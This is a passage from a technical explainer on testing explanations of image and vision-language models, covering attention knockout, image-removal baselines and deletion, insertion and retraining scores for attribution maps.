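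Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a network learns its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so swapping in new weights for one input creates a combination of parameters that training would never have produced. They instead trained whole networks to match the original's predictions with different attention weights, which proved harder. When they used the weights to guide a simpler model, the original ones worked better than the alternatives. They also argued that one explanation can be valid even if others exist. On some datasets, however, a network that weighted every word equally did about as well as the original, so the learned weights can't have explained much there.

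An image model's prediction can also have several valid explanations, much as one photograph can have several sets of pixels that are each sufficient for the prediction. But readers usually assume that a bright region on an attention map is necessary. Both sides' experiments used models with one attention layer, so they don't settle the question for image models, which have many.

 

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, asked two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colour, material or shape of an object and tested what the attention weights could reveal. They scored the tests by AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Attention from the object's name to the image separated the object's region from the rest almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00 for LLaVA and 0.96 for Qwen. It was much worse at showing whether a proposed colour,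 material or shape was right (0.83, 0.78 and 0.69 for LLaVA). A classifier that used the content of the image tokens reached 0.97, 0.97 and 0.91.

They also increased the attention from the text to the correct object, using boxes drawn by people to locate it. This corrected 25.2% of the wrong answers for which the classifier had found the right evidence in the image tokens, and 12% of the others. Attention weights therefore affect answers, but about three quarters of the errors in the first group remained. They estimate that the evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. "Present" means that a trained classifier could extract the evidence, which doesn't guarantee that the model itself could.

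### Attention as the outcome of a probe

A baseline probe can also take the attention weights as its outcome:

1. Run the network on the photograph and store the weights a_j that a chosen token, such as the class token, gives to every token j.
2. Replace one region with the baseline, leave all other pixels as they were, and store the new weights a′_j.
3. Compute how much attention moved, ½ · Σ_j |a′_j − a_j|, which runs from 0 to 1.
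4. Repeat with a region of the same size elsewhere and with a second baseline.

The last step is needed because the filler can attract attention itself. A black square on a lawn is a conspicuous object.

Attention weights add up to 1, so when one falls, at least one other must rise. Suppose the replaced region's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.2, while two other regions go from 0.3 to 0.48 and from 0.2 to 0.32. The formula gives 0.3. The other two regions still receive 60% and 40% of the remaining attention, as they did before the change, so their relative weighting hasn't changed. Comparing these shares avoids mistaking the rise in their weights for a gain in importance.

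Choosing the token, layer and heads in advance also helps. A ViT-Base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and every head has 197 × 197 weights, for a total of about 5.6 million per image. A search through all of them will nearly always find a large change somewhere.

This kind of probe can suggest which region substitutes for another. Suppose an image shows two sheep, A and B, and hiding A lowers the "sheep" score only from 0.9 to 0.7. The score alone doesn't show what kept it up, but if the attention that went to A now goes to B, then B is a good candidate, and hiding both sheep would test it. The score can also change when the attention doesn't. If someone recolours a ripe tomato green, the network may give it the same weight as before but take in different content.

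A shift in attention may not affect the output. To test whether it does, the experimenter can run the network on the altered image while forcing it to use the attention weights from the original image. If this removes part of the score change caused by the alteration, that part depended on the shift in attention.

In most vision-language models, the image tokens come before the question, and each token can attend only to earlier ones. As Veikherman and colleagues point out, the image tokens are therefore the same for every question. Only attention from the question and answer tokens can show which parts of the image a particular question required.

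### Blocking attention to the image

Attention knockout uses the same operation as removing patches by attention masking, but it can block attention between only some tokens. For example, it can stop the answer tokens from attending to the image while still letting the question tokens do so.

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, used attention knockout to trace how visual information reaches a model's description of a picture. They compared the objects named in the descriptions with and without the knockout, using an F1 score that is 1 for a perfect match. When they blocked the generated tokens from attending to the image, the score was still 0.4, because information could travel through the question tokens. When they blocked the question tokens instead, the description failed completely, even though the generated tokens could still attend to the image. The question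 tokens therefore seem to hold a summary of the whole picture, but direct access to the image also mattered, since 0.4 is far below 1.

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, asked when a model can do without that direct access. Their measure is the knockout loss:

knockout loss = accuracy without the block − accuracy with the block

The block applied to every attention head, from a chosen layer or a chosen point in the answer onwards. Everything the model had already computed stayed in place. Most experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers, on drawings of coloured shapes and on photographs.

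When the model gave only a final count, blocking the answer tokens from attending to the image caused no observed loss of accuracy. Blocking the question tokens lowered accuracy if the block began before about layer 44, or about layer 24 for photographs. The model evidently extracted the information for its count from the image while processing the question.

When the model reasoned in words first, blocking the answer tokens caused a loss, which was 24 or 28 percentage points on one set of 50 drawings, depending on technical settings. The loss was about a third smaller when the block began after 32 tokens, and small when it began after 64. To check whether the instruction to reason was responsible, Osaka and colleagues kept it but forced the model to answer at once, and the loss disappeared. The loss could therefore depend on the reasoning itself or just on the longer answer.

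Reasoning in words did not make the model more accurate on the photographs, but it made the answers depend on continued access to the image. With the block in place, reasoned answers were less accurate than direct ones.

### Attributes in text and swapped images

Osaka and colleagues then supplied some of the visual information as text. A list of every object's colour, shape and position removed the knockout loss, even though it didn't state the count. The same list without colours did not remove the loss, and neither did unrelated text of the same length. The result was similar for photographs, but there the full list included the answer.

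A correct earlier answer was not enough either. In one task, the earlier answer named the quarter of the drawing that contained the only red triangle, and the model then had to count the blue objects in that quarter. The name of the quarter gave no information about blue objects. The loss stayed near zero when the answer also listed the colours, but not when an answer of the same length listed only shapes.

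The model's own text had a similar effect. Osaka and colleagues compared a block just before the model first wrote a colour it needed with a block after it had written enough to determine the count. The earlier block caused a loss of 16.7 points, while the later one caused none. They could not separate the effect of writing the colours from that of time, since the model may also have reached an answer by then.

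A loss can come from missing information or from the disruption that the block causes. To tell these apart, the researchers swapped the image's stored states instead of blocking the image. A transformer stores each token's key and value so that later tokens can use them. The researchers replaced those of the image tokens with ones from a second drawing, in which the counted objects had other colours, and kept the text written so far. Swapping before the model had written the colours moved its answers towards the count in the second drawing. Swapping afterwards had no observed effect. Recolouring an object in a different quarter changed accuracy by only 1.2 points, within the margin of error, so the shift in answers depended on the relevant content and not just on the swap.

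Visible text doesn't tell the whole story, however. In a further test, the model continued from the same 64 tokens of text, either with or without letting the question tokens attend to the image. The block on the answer tokens began after those 64 tokens:

| How the model wrote the 64 tokens | Question's access when continuing | Accuracy without block | Accuracy with block | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
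| With access | Yes | 87% | 81% | 6 |
| With access | No | 80% | 66% | 14 |
| Without access | Yes | 83% | 67% | 16 |
| Without access | No | 69% | 33% | 36 |

The loss was larger for the same words when the question tokens had been unable to attend to the image, so some of the useful information must be in the model's internal states, not in the text. A model that always gave the same answer would score the 33% shown in the last row.

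A second model, InternVL3-14B, showed the same contrast between direct and step-by-step answers. The effect of descriptions in the two-question task was less clear in that model, and Osaka and colleagues ran the swap only on Qwen.

### What a loss of zero leaves open

A knockout loss of zero doesn't mean that the model didn't use the image. For the direct answers, blocking attention from the answer tokens to the image caused no loss, yet the answers depended on the image through the question tokens. An experimenter who tried only this block might have concluded that the model was guessing from the text.

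Osaka and colleagues add that when one route is blocked, another may take over, much as one seal can stand in for the other. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. If blocking a route makes ten correct answers wrong and happens to correct ten wrong ones, accuracy is unchanged even though 20 answers depended on that route.

The number of examples limits the conclusion too. If none of n answers changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as

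1 − 0.025^(1/n)

at the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. For 100 images that is 3.6%, and for 50 it is 7.1%.

A large loss also needs careful interpretation. In the last row of the table, 43 of the 67 wrong answers stated that the object from the first question was the only one present. The block had pushed the model into one particular mistake, so the 36-point loss doesn't measure how much visual information the model had lost.

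### Taking away the whole image

The baseline can also replace the entire picture. The accuracy that survives then shows how often the text alone is enough, and the drop shows how much the image adds. As with single patches, there are several ways to do it. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Staying VIGILant*, compared four:

| Whole-image baseline | What the model can still use | Score after training |
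|---|---|---|
| Black | A black picture, which is content too | 84.7 |
| Blurred | Colours and rough layout | 85.6 |
| Shuffled | Colours and fragments without the layout | 85.9 |
| Unreachable | Text only, since no text token can attend to the intact image | 86.9 |

The scores do not show how much accuracy survives without the image. Xiao and colleagues used each baseline to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then tested the copies with the image visible, on questions about whether an object is present. The training rewards a large value of

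log p(answer with the image) − log p(answer with the baseline)

If a good answer has a probability of 0.8 with the image and 0.7 without it, the difference in natural log probability is 0.13. If the probability without the image is 0.1, the difference is 2.08. The unreachable image worked best, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the unnatural inputs that the other baselines create. That explanation fits Jain and colleagues' findings on blacked-out patches, but a spread of 2.2 points on one benchmark is modest support for it.

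An unreachable or missing image isn't neutral either, because these models usually had an image in training. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) gave text-only exam questions to LLaVA and to Vicuna, the language model inside it, and LLaVA did consistently worse. Accuracy without an image can therefore understate how well the questions can be answered from the text alone, which makes the image's contribution look larger than it is.

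### How much accuracy survives

Even so, models often keep much of their accuracy when the visual input is removed. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, on six image and video benchmarks. Without any images or video, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. *MMGist* (2026) found text-only accuracies of 66.7% on AI2D, a diagram benchmark, and 51.2% on MMMU, which contains expert-level questions. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 57.1% on the video benchmark MMVU without the video.

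Random guessing explains part of this. On questions with four options, a model that scores 60% with the image would keep 42% of its accuracy by guessing without it. But Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images, and it beat both the leading vision-language models and the radiologists on held-out questions. Guessing can't explain that result, so the model must have inferred many answers from the wording and structure of the questions.

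Accuracy fell when Asadi and colleagues told models that the image was missing and asked them to guess. When they didn't mention that it was missing, the models usually described a picture that didn't exist and based their answers on it. A test that announces the missing image may therefore underestimate how accurately a model can answer without one.

Other questions require the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) found that open models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and only 5% to 9% without it. High accuracy without the image therefore reflects the benchmark as much as the model.

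It also reveals little about any single answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each response with the one the model gives without the image, because the response alone doesn't show whether the model used the picture. Identical answers don't prove that the model ignored the picture, since the text and the image may each be enough to produce the answer. A picture that contradicts the expected answer, such as one of a three-legged animal, is a better test.

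Tracking probabilities also helps. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and Walter (2026) found that removing a large share of the image tokens barely lowered accuracy on a common hallucination benchmark, but the model's internal support for the correct answer could weaken even when its answer stayed the same.

### Checking a medical report phrase by phrase

A written report makes many claims about one image, and some may rest on the image while others don't. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, probe each claim separately. Their method, CLEAR, works as follows:

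1. Split the model's report into short clinical phrases, such as "the heart is enlarged".
2. Use a second model to find the region of the scan that each phrase refers to. If it finds none, use the whole image.
3. Blur that region and ask the first model for a new report.
4. Measure how closely any phrase in the new report matches the original one, and how much the match between the phrase and the image has dropped.
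5. Combine these and a few other clues into a risk that the scan doesn't support the phrase.

If "the heart is enlarged" reappears after the heart has become a smudge, the model may have written it out of habit.

On chest X-ray reports by the model MedGemma, CLEAR gave an unsupported phrase a higher risk than a supported one 79.75% of the time, compared with 76.60% for the next-best method and 50% for guessing. Its lead was larger for another medical model, Lingshu (74.96% against 65.22%), but it scored lower than the best other method on one set of short answers by LLaVA-Med (73.30% against 75.55%). In most of these tests, two language models had labelled the phrases by comparing them with reference texts, so Zou and colleagues also built a set of 200 phrases, half of them altered in one detail such as left or right, and had clinicians review the labels. CLEAR also scored higher than the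 other methods on this set.

The choice of baseline hardly mattered. Blurring, masking, the mean value and noise all gave between 79.60% and 79.75% for MedGemma on the main dataset. The largest gap was for LLaVA-Med on another dataset, with 75.67% for blur and 78.40% for the mean. The four fillers may still affect the model differently, because some of CLEAR's clues, such as how well the phrase matched the original scan, don't involve the filler and could keep the result steady.

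Phrases about something normal or absent are the hardest. They made up 79.6% of the false alarms and 87.4% of the missed errors, although they are also very common in X-ray reports. When a report says "No pleural effusion", there is no finding to blur. Blurring the area where fluid would appear is unlikely to change the sentence, so the phrase can stay the same whether or not the model used the scan. Zou and colleagues therefore treat the response to blurring as one clue among several, not as proof of what caused a phrase.

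## Scoring maps by deleting and inserting pixels

Researchers check an attribution map by removing the pixels it ranks highest and recording how quickly the model's score falls. They need a test like this because the correct map for an ordinary network is unknown. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem, since people need attribution methods to find out how a model works but would have to know how it works to judge the methods.

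### The two tests

Petsiuk and colleagues gave the tests their usual form in the RISE paper. The deletion test starts from the photograph and replaces its parts with the baseline, beginning with the part that the map ranks highest. The insertion test starts from an image that contains only the baseline and restores the parts in the same order. With N steps,

deletion score = [1 / (N + 1)] · Σ_k f(image with the top k parts replaced)

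insertion score = [1 / (N + 1)] · Σ_k f(image with only the top k parts visible)

where k runs from 0 to N. Each score is the area under a curve that plots f against the share of the image changed so far. A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Suppose a photograph has four regions: a dog's face, its body, sky and grass. The model's probability for "dog" is 0.9 with the face and body visible, 0.6 with only the face, 0.4 with only the body and 0.1 with neither. Map A ranks the regions face, body, sky, grass. Map B wrongly ranks the sky first, then face, body and grass.

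| Regions changed | A, deletion | A, insertion | B, deletion | B, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Map A scores better on both tests. Tests on real images use finer steps. For example, *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* (Walker, Jha and Ewetz, 2025) uses 224 steps of 224 pixels each.

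Deletion and insertion scores depend only on how a map ranks the parts of an image, so a map that gives the face 0.9 and the body 0.01 scores the same as one that gives them 0.5 and 0.49. A variant called magnitude-aligned scoring also takes the values themselves into account. At each step of the insertion test, it compares the model's score with the share of the map's total importance restored so far, then subtracts the average gap from the insertion score. In an example from Walker and colleagues, a map with an insertion score of 0.896 has an average gap of 0.223, which leaves 0.673.

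The two tests can favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) tested its own method, HSIC, with coarser and finer grids on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the network MobileNetV2. A finer grid improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. The paper uses this to explain why RISE, which has coarse masks, does best on insertion and HSIC does best on deletion. Reporting only one of the tests may therefore favour maps with a particular level of detail.

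### A baseline in the map and another in the test

The deletion and insertion tests replace pixels, so they need a baseline, as most attribution methods do. A map has an advantage if the method that made it uses the same baseline as the test.

On handwritten digits, Covert and colleagues found that maps scored best when they were made with the same removal method as the test. This held both for setting removed pixels to zero and for using a surrogate, a second network trained to work with partial images. Shapley values did well with both methods. Covert and colleagues attributed this to the tests using masks of every size, which the Shapley formula also covers.

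*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) also found that Shapley values score best when their filler matches the test's. On a combined score where a random map gets 0 and higher is better, Shapley values scored 0.47 with a matching filler. Even with the least suitable filler they scored 0.40, still ahead of the best method of any other kind, at 0.35.

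Using the same baseline to make a map and to test it may not be a flaw. A map made with black shows which pixels matter compared with black, and a test with black checks exactly that. A map made with grey could be right about which pixels matter compared with grey and still score worse on the test with black. This becomes a problem when a paper tests both maps with black and reports that one method is more faithful than the other.

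### Eleven baselines on one network

Picard and colleagues examined how much the choice of baseline can change the ranking of attribution methods. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet50 and 11 baselines. The baselines included the colours, noise and shuffled pixels described earlier, as well as two that split the image into waves of different widths and shuffled either the waves' strengths or their positions.

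The deletion ranking changed with the baseline, so someone could promote a particular method by picking a baseline that favored it.

The insertion ranking, based on 14,000 maps, looked much more stable. This is odd, because insertion should depend on the baseline as much as deletion does. To find out why, Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image was from ordinary ones in the network's internal representation. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images. In contrast, most of the deletion score came from a few early steps, when the images were still fairly ordinary.

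In the four-region example, images with at most one region replaced supply 81% of map A's deletion total, because the score drops sharply after that. They supply only 53% of its insertion total. A good map makes the score rise early during insertion, when most of the image is still baseline, so a better map's insertion total depends more on strange images.

Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion mostly gives high scores to maps that return the network to familiar input in the fewest steps. Such a ranking could be the same for every baseline without reflecting what the network relies on in the original photograph. The measurements fit this explanation but don't directly show that the insertion ranking is wrong.

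Insertion became slightly unstable in a test with a ViT, nine baselines and 6,000 maps, and deletion was as unreliable as before. Picard and colleagues suspect that the change in insertion comes from the architecture and the way the network was trained.

### The same problem in a linear model

Strange images can't be the whole explanation, because the optimal map changes with the baseline even in a model where the effect of changing a pixel doesn't depend on how strange the image is. In the linear model from earlier, f(x) = Σ w_i x_i over d pixels, setting pixel i to zero lowers the score by w_i x_i.

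Number the pixels in the order of their removal. The first is missing from all d altered images, the second from d − 1 of them, and the last from only one. The scores of the altered images therefore add up to

d · f(x) − [d · w₁x₁ + (d − 1) · w₂x₂ + … + 1 · w_d x_d]

This total is lowest when the largest products w·x come first, since they then get the largest multipliers. Any method that ranks pixels by w·x is optimal. In this model, such methods include occlusion, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, the gradient multiplied by the input, and RISE, which adds the same constant to every pixel's score. A map of plain gradients ranks pixels by w alone, so it is generally not optimal.

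If the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel instead of setting it to zero, the score again changes by half the pixel's weight w on average, so the best order depends only on w. Picard and colleagues conclude that plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, are both optimal for this test.

That conclusion has a sign error. Adding the noise to a pixel with a positive weight raises the score, so disturbing the pixels with the smallest weights first gives the lowest deletion score. This order is the reverse of the gradient ranking. The main point still holds, because a ranking by w·x is not optimal in general. In the experiments, the noise baselines replaced pixels rather than adding to them. For uniform noise, replacing a pixel lowers the score by w(x − ½) on average, which gives another order.

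Adding a third pixel, R, to P and Q from the earlier example shows the difference:

| Pixel | w | x | Drop when set to 0 | Average rise when noise is added | Average drop when noise replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Q | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| R | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 |

The best deletion order is R, Q, P with zeros; Q, P, R with added noise; and Q, R, P with replacement noise. A gradient map gives a fourth order, R, P, Q. With zeros, the model's output over the three altered images averages 0.43 in the best order and 0.67 in the gradient order, even though the gradient map lists the model's weights exactly. In this model, the best deletion order is also the best insertion order, so running both tests with the same baseline doesn't help.

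### An image that activates nothing

A real network adds the trade-off described earlier, in which fixed baselines that remove more evidence also produce stranger images. Picard and colleagues therefore compute a baseline image for each network. They hold the strength of every wave at its average over the dataset and adjust only the waves' positions φ to minimise

‖ f_ℓ(image with positions φ) ‖²

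where f_ℓ is the vector that enters the network's final layer. If this vector reached zero, the class scores would consist only of the final layer's built-in constants. The network's internal distance from this image to the nearest training image would also be limited to the length of the shortest training vector, so the image could not be arbitrarily strange by that measure.

They require the baseline to depend on the network but not on the photograph, because a filler computed from the photograph can restore the deleted evidence, as an inpainter does with the snow in the husky photograph. The optimisation may not find the best possible image, and its better trade-off is only indirect evidence that the resulting rankings are right.

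### Black patches on breast scans

The choice of filler can also hide differences between methods. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a transformer to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, and ran the deletion test in four ways. Three replaced patches with a fixed intensity, and the fourth used attention masking.

These deletion scores are averaged over the three classes, and lower is better. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM come from work on convolutional networks. Grad-CAM weights a network's internal feature maps by their gradients for one class, and HiResCAM is a refinement of it. Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout combine attention weights with gradients.

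| Map | Black | White | Scan's lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the best method beat a random order by 0.009 and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176, using the same classifier and maps.

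The value 0.355 is close to 0.333, the average across the classes for a classifier that gives the same three probabilities for every scan. The first few black patches seem to have pushed the model close to that state, so the choice of later patches hardly mattered.

Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking, but their results also show that replacing pixels can work reasonably well. Their "black" filler was outside the range of intensities in the test scans. When they使用 each scan's own lowest intensity instead, the best method's lead over random was 0.153, nearly as large as with attention masking. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against extreme fillers than against fillers in general.

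The ranking at the top also depends on how many patches the test covers. Gradient Attention Rollout tied with Grad-CAM on the full attention-masking test but did better over the first 30% of patches (0.110 against 0.117).

Attention maps have another disadvantage in such comparisons, because they are the same for every class while a Grad-CAM map is made for one. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, the score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the 0.407 for plain last-layer attention. So at least part of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over attention comes from being made for a specific class.

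These results come from 116 test scans and one classifier with an accuracy of 57%. Poolpol and colleagues point out that a map can be faithful to a weak classifier, but the methods may rank differently on a stronger classifier.

### Retraining after removal

If the network fails because it has never processed masked images, one remedy is to train it on them. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed such a test, remove and retrain (ROAR), in 2019:

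1. Make an attribution map for every image in the dataset, including the training images.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat for other shares.

If a map is good, removing the pixels it ranks highest should make accuracy fall sharply, since the evidence is gone and the new network was trained on images containing the filler. For many popular methods, accuracy fell no more than it did when pixels were removed at random.

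In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue that the test is largely at fault. The original network may not have used every useful clue in the data. If two clues are redundant and it learned only one, deleting the pixels marked by a correct map will leave the other clue in place, and the new network will learn that one instead.

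A second leak, called the sign issue, arises because ROAR removes the pixels with the highest values first. Pixels with strongly negative values remain, and these often lie on the object. Suppose a feature raises the logit for "kite" by 1 and the logit for "eagle" by 2. If these are the only two classes and their logits start equal, the probability of "kite" falls from 0.50 to 0.27. The feature gets a negative value for "kite" even though it is evidence for a bird of that kind. Once the stronger evidence is gone, a retrained network can use this feature to recognise kites.

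One fix is to rank pixels by their absolute attributions. In an experiment with integrated gradients, removing 90% of the pixels in this order brought accuracy 6% below that of random removal. Redundancy is still a problem, so Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-ranked pixels, remove the others and look for high accuracy after retraining. This test is fairer because the map only has to identify enough evidence, not all of it.

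A brief adjustment of the network's final layer also replaces full retraining to save time. Using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds makes this about 100 times faster. The other layers stay unchanged, which also keeps the test closer to the original network.

They then compared accuracy after keeping the top-ranked pixels with accuracy after removing them, over a range of shares. The figures below measure the area between the two curves, so higher is better:

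| Dataset and network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 |
| STL-10, EfficientNet | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 |
| ImageNet, Swin transformer | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 |

Cai and colleagues regard the order in the first three rows as a success because theory predicts it. Validating the test this way is risky, since its purpose was to check whether the theory holds for real networks. Integrated gradients also had an advantage because the test replaced removed pixels with the same baseline that the method uses.

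The last row contradicts the expectation, as integrated gradients did little better than a random order on the Swin transformer. One explanation from Cai and colleagues is that effects can cancel along the path from the baseline to the photograph. For f = (x₁ − x₂)², the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) always has x₁ = x₂, so the slopes are zero and both inputs get a score of zero, even though changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise along the path, which avoids this cancellation, raised the result on that network to 30.05.

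Retraining has another weakness, which keeping pixels doesn't remove. The pattern of kept pixels can itself reveal the class, as the shape of the gap seems to have done when Covert, Kim and Lee retrained their classifier. Hesse and colleagues avoid this by training the model on images with only one patch deleted. They then delete single patches from test images and measure how well the drops in output match the order of the map's values. These images resemble the training images, and the deletions provably leak no information about the class. But deleting one patch at a time misses redundant evidence, as occlusion does.

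### Filling a gap from its edges

ROAD, a test that Yao Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, changes the filler instead. It uses noisy linear imputation, which replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little random noise. When adjacent pixels are missing, their values depend on one another, so the computer solves for all of them at once. For example, if a row has brightnesses 100, missing, missing, 40, setting each missing pixel to the average of its two neighbours gives 80 and 60.

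This filler leaves no sharp outline around the gap, and its noise makes it harder for a network to detect which pixels are artificial, so less information leaks through the shape of the mask. It also takes far less computation than a generative model. But because the filler is estimated smoothly from the surrounding pixels, some of the original content can survive, as it does with blur.

Cai and colleagues object to testing a map with a filler other than its own baseline. Most attribution methods define importance relative to a particular baseline, so a test with another filler measures a different kind of importance from the one the map shows. They make the same objection to generated fillers, and add that these give the experimenter less control over what goes into the gap. Their objection conflicts with the complaint that matching baselines favour the map being tested, since any other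 baseline may penalise it unfairly. The solution is probably to decide first which comparison matters for the question, and then use that baseline for both the maps and the test.

### Combining both orders of removal

Blücher and colleagues looked for a score less sensitive to the filler. They built 40 removal settings from five fillers, four region counts and two versions of ResNet50, and used each to rank the same attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. The deletion test, which removes the most important regions first, produced 17 different rankings, while removing the least important first produced 23. The second test is equivalent to insertion, which goes through the same images in reverse order.

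They described each setting by r, the network's average probability for the original class as regions were removed in random order. A low r means that this probability falls quickly whichever regions are removed first, which suggests that the masked images are unlike those the network was trained on.

The choice of filler affected r most, followed by the number of regions, the network and the shape of the regions. Filling with a diffusion model gave the highest values, close to those from dropping tokens in a ViT. Pieces of other photographs gave low values, apparently because their content did not fit the rest of the picture. Training also mattered. A ResNet50 trained with heavily altered images still gave confident predictions when flat patches covered much of the picture, while a standard one did not.

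The deletion rankings agreed with one another in settings where r was high. In settings where r was low, a random order beat established attribution methods on both tests, so those settings are useless for comparing maps.

The value of r also limits how much each test can reveal. A perfect map can improve on a random order by at most r in the deletion test, because the score can't fall below 0. In the insertion test it can improve by at most 1 − r. If r is 0.2, deletion has little room to separate good maps from bad ones and insertion has plenty. Blücher and colleagues therefore combine the two:

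symmetric relevance gain = insertion score − deletion score

A random order scores 0 in every setting, and the upper limit is always 1. In the four-region example, map A scores 0.36 and map B scores 0.04.

The combined score produced 7 different rankings, down from 23 and 17 for the two separate scores, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring or low-ranked methods. Blücher and colleagues consider the disagreement resolved. Picard and colleagues tried the same score with 10 baselines and 12 methods and found that the ranking still changed with the baseline. They suspect that the original study lacked fillers that remove a lot of information. If so, the combined score is stable only across fillers that remove little information, which is useful but weaker than what Blücher and colleagues concluded.

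A high r is not proof of a good filler either, since a generator that restores the evidence also keeps the probability high.

The repaired scores also rank methods differently. On a ResNet50, the combined score put plain gradients slightly ahead of integrated gradients (0.25 against 0.23), whereas Cai and colleagues' test put integrated gradients far ahead. Blücher and colleagues used the absolute values of the gradients and averaged them over 25 large regions, which may explain part of the difference. Agreement across fillers is weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer. *F-Fidelity* (2024) tested another proposed repair against a known ranking of attribution methods, and reports that it recovers the ranking better than earlier scores do.

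### Maps optimised for the score

A score used to rank methods can also be optimised directly, as Wang and Wang (2024) did with the deletion score in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*. According to Cai and colleagues, the pixel orders that maximise the change in the prediction stray from the purpose of an explanation, which is to reflect how the model behaves.

Walker and colleagues do the same thing deliberately with MDA, a method for ViTs. It starts from a blurred image and repeatedly restores the patch that raises the class probability most, until the probability reaches 90% of its original value. On a ViT-Base this took about 48 of the 196 patches. It then ranks the remaining patches from least to most important by starting from a black image and repeatedly restoring the patch that leaves the probability lowest.

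On 5,000 photographs, MDA scored 0.856 on insertion, while TIS, the best of seven other methods, scored 0.761. MDA's deletion score was worse, at 0.232 against 0.196. Walker and colleagues explain that MDA chooses the first patches in its order to help insertion, which can hurt deletion.

In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a second network, AHA, to produce maps that do well on both tests. Ordinary training can't optimise an order directly, because a tiny change in the map either leaves the order unchanged or swaps two regions. They therefore train with a soft order, in which a region can be partly first and partly second. Training takes about four and a half hours on four graphics processors. AHA then produces a map in 0.016 seconds, compared with 13.6 seconds for MDA.

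Schinagl and colleagues knew that such a network might learn to exploit quirks of the classifier, as unconstrained mask searches do. So during training they removed whole regions from a randomly sized and positioned grid, and penalised isolated peaks in the map.

MDA's lead depended heavily on the test conditions. On all 50,000 validation images, Schinagl and colleagues measured insertion scores of 0.611 for MDA and 0.638 for TIS, averaged over black, grey and blurred baselines. MDA also trailed with the blurred baseline alone (0.656 against 0.688), so adding the black and grey baselines doesn't fully explain the reversal. The tests also differed in their images and blur strength.

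A comparison on MDA's own 5,000 images is cleaner, because only the test changes. Both columns show the result of removing the least important parts first minus the result of removing the most important first, and higher is better:

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD |
|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.555 |

MDA beats TIS on the scores MDA optimises but loses to it on ROAD. AHA beats TIS on both, but its lead shrinks from 0.151 to 0.012 on ROAD. The two columns may not use exactly the same scale, so these leads are only roughly comparable. Even so, most of what these methods gained by optimising one test did not carry over to a similar test that fills in the deleted pixels differently.

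## Testing probes where the right answer is known

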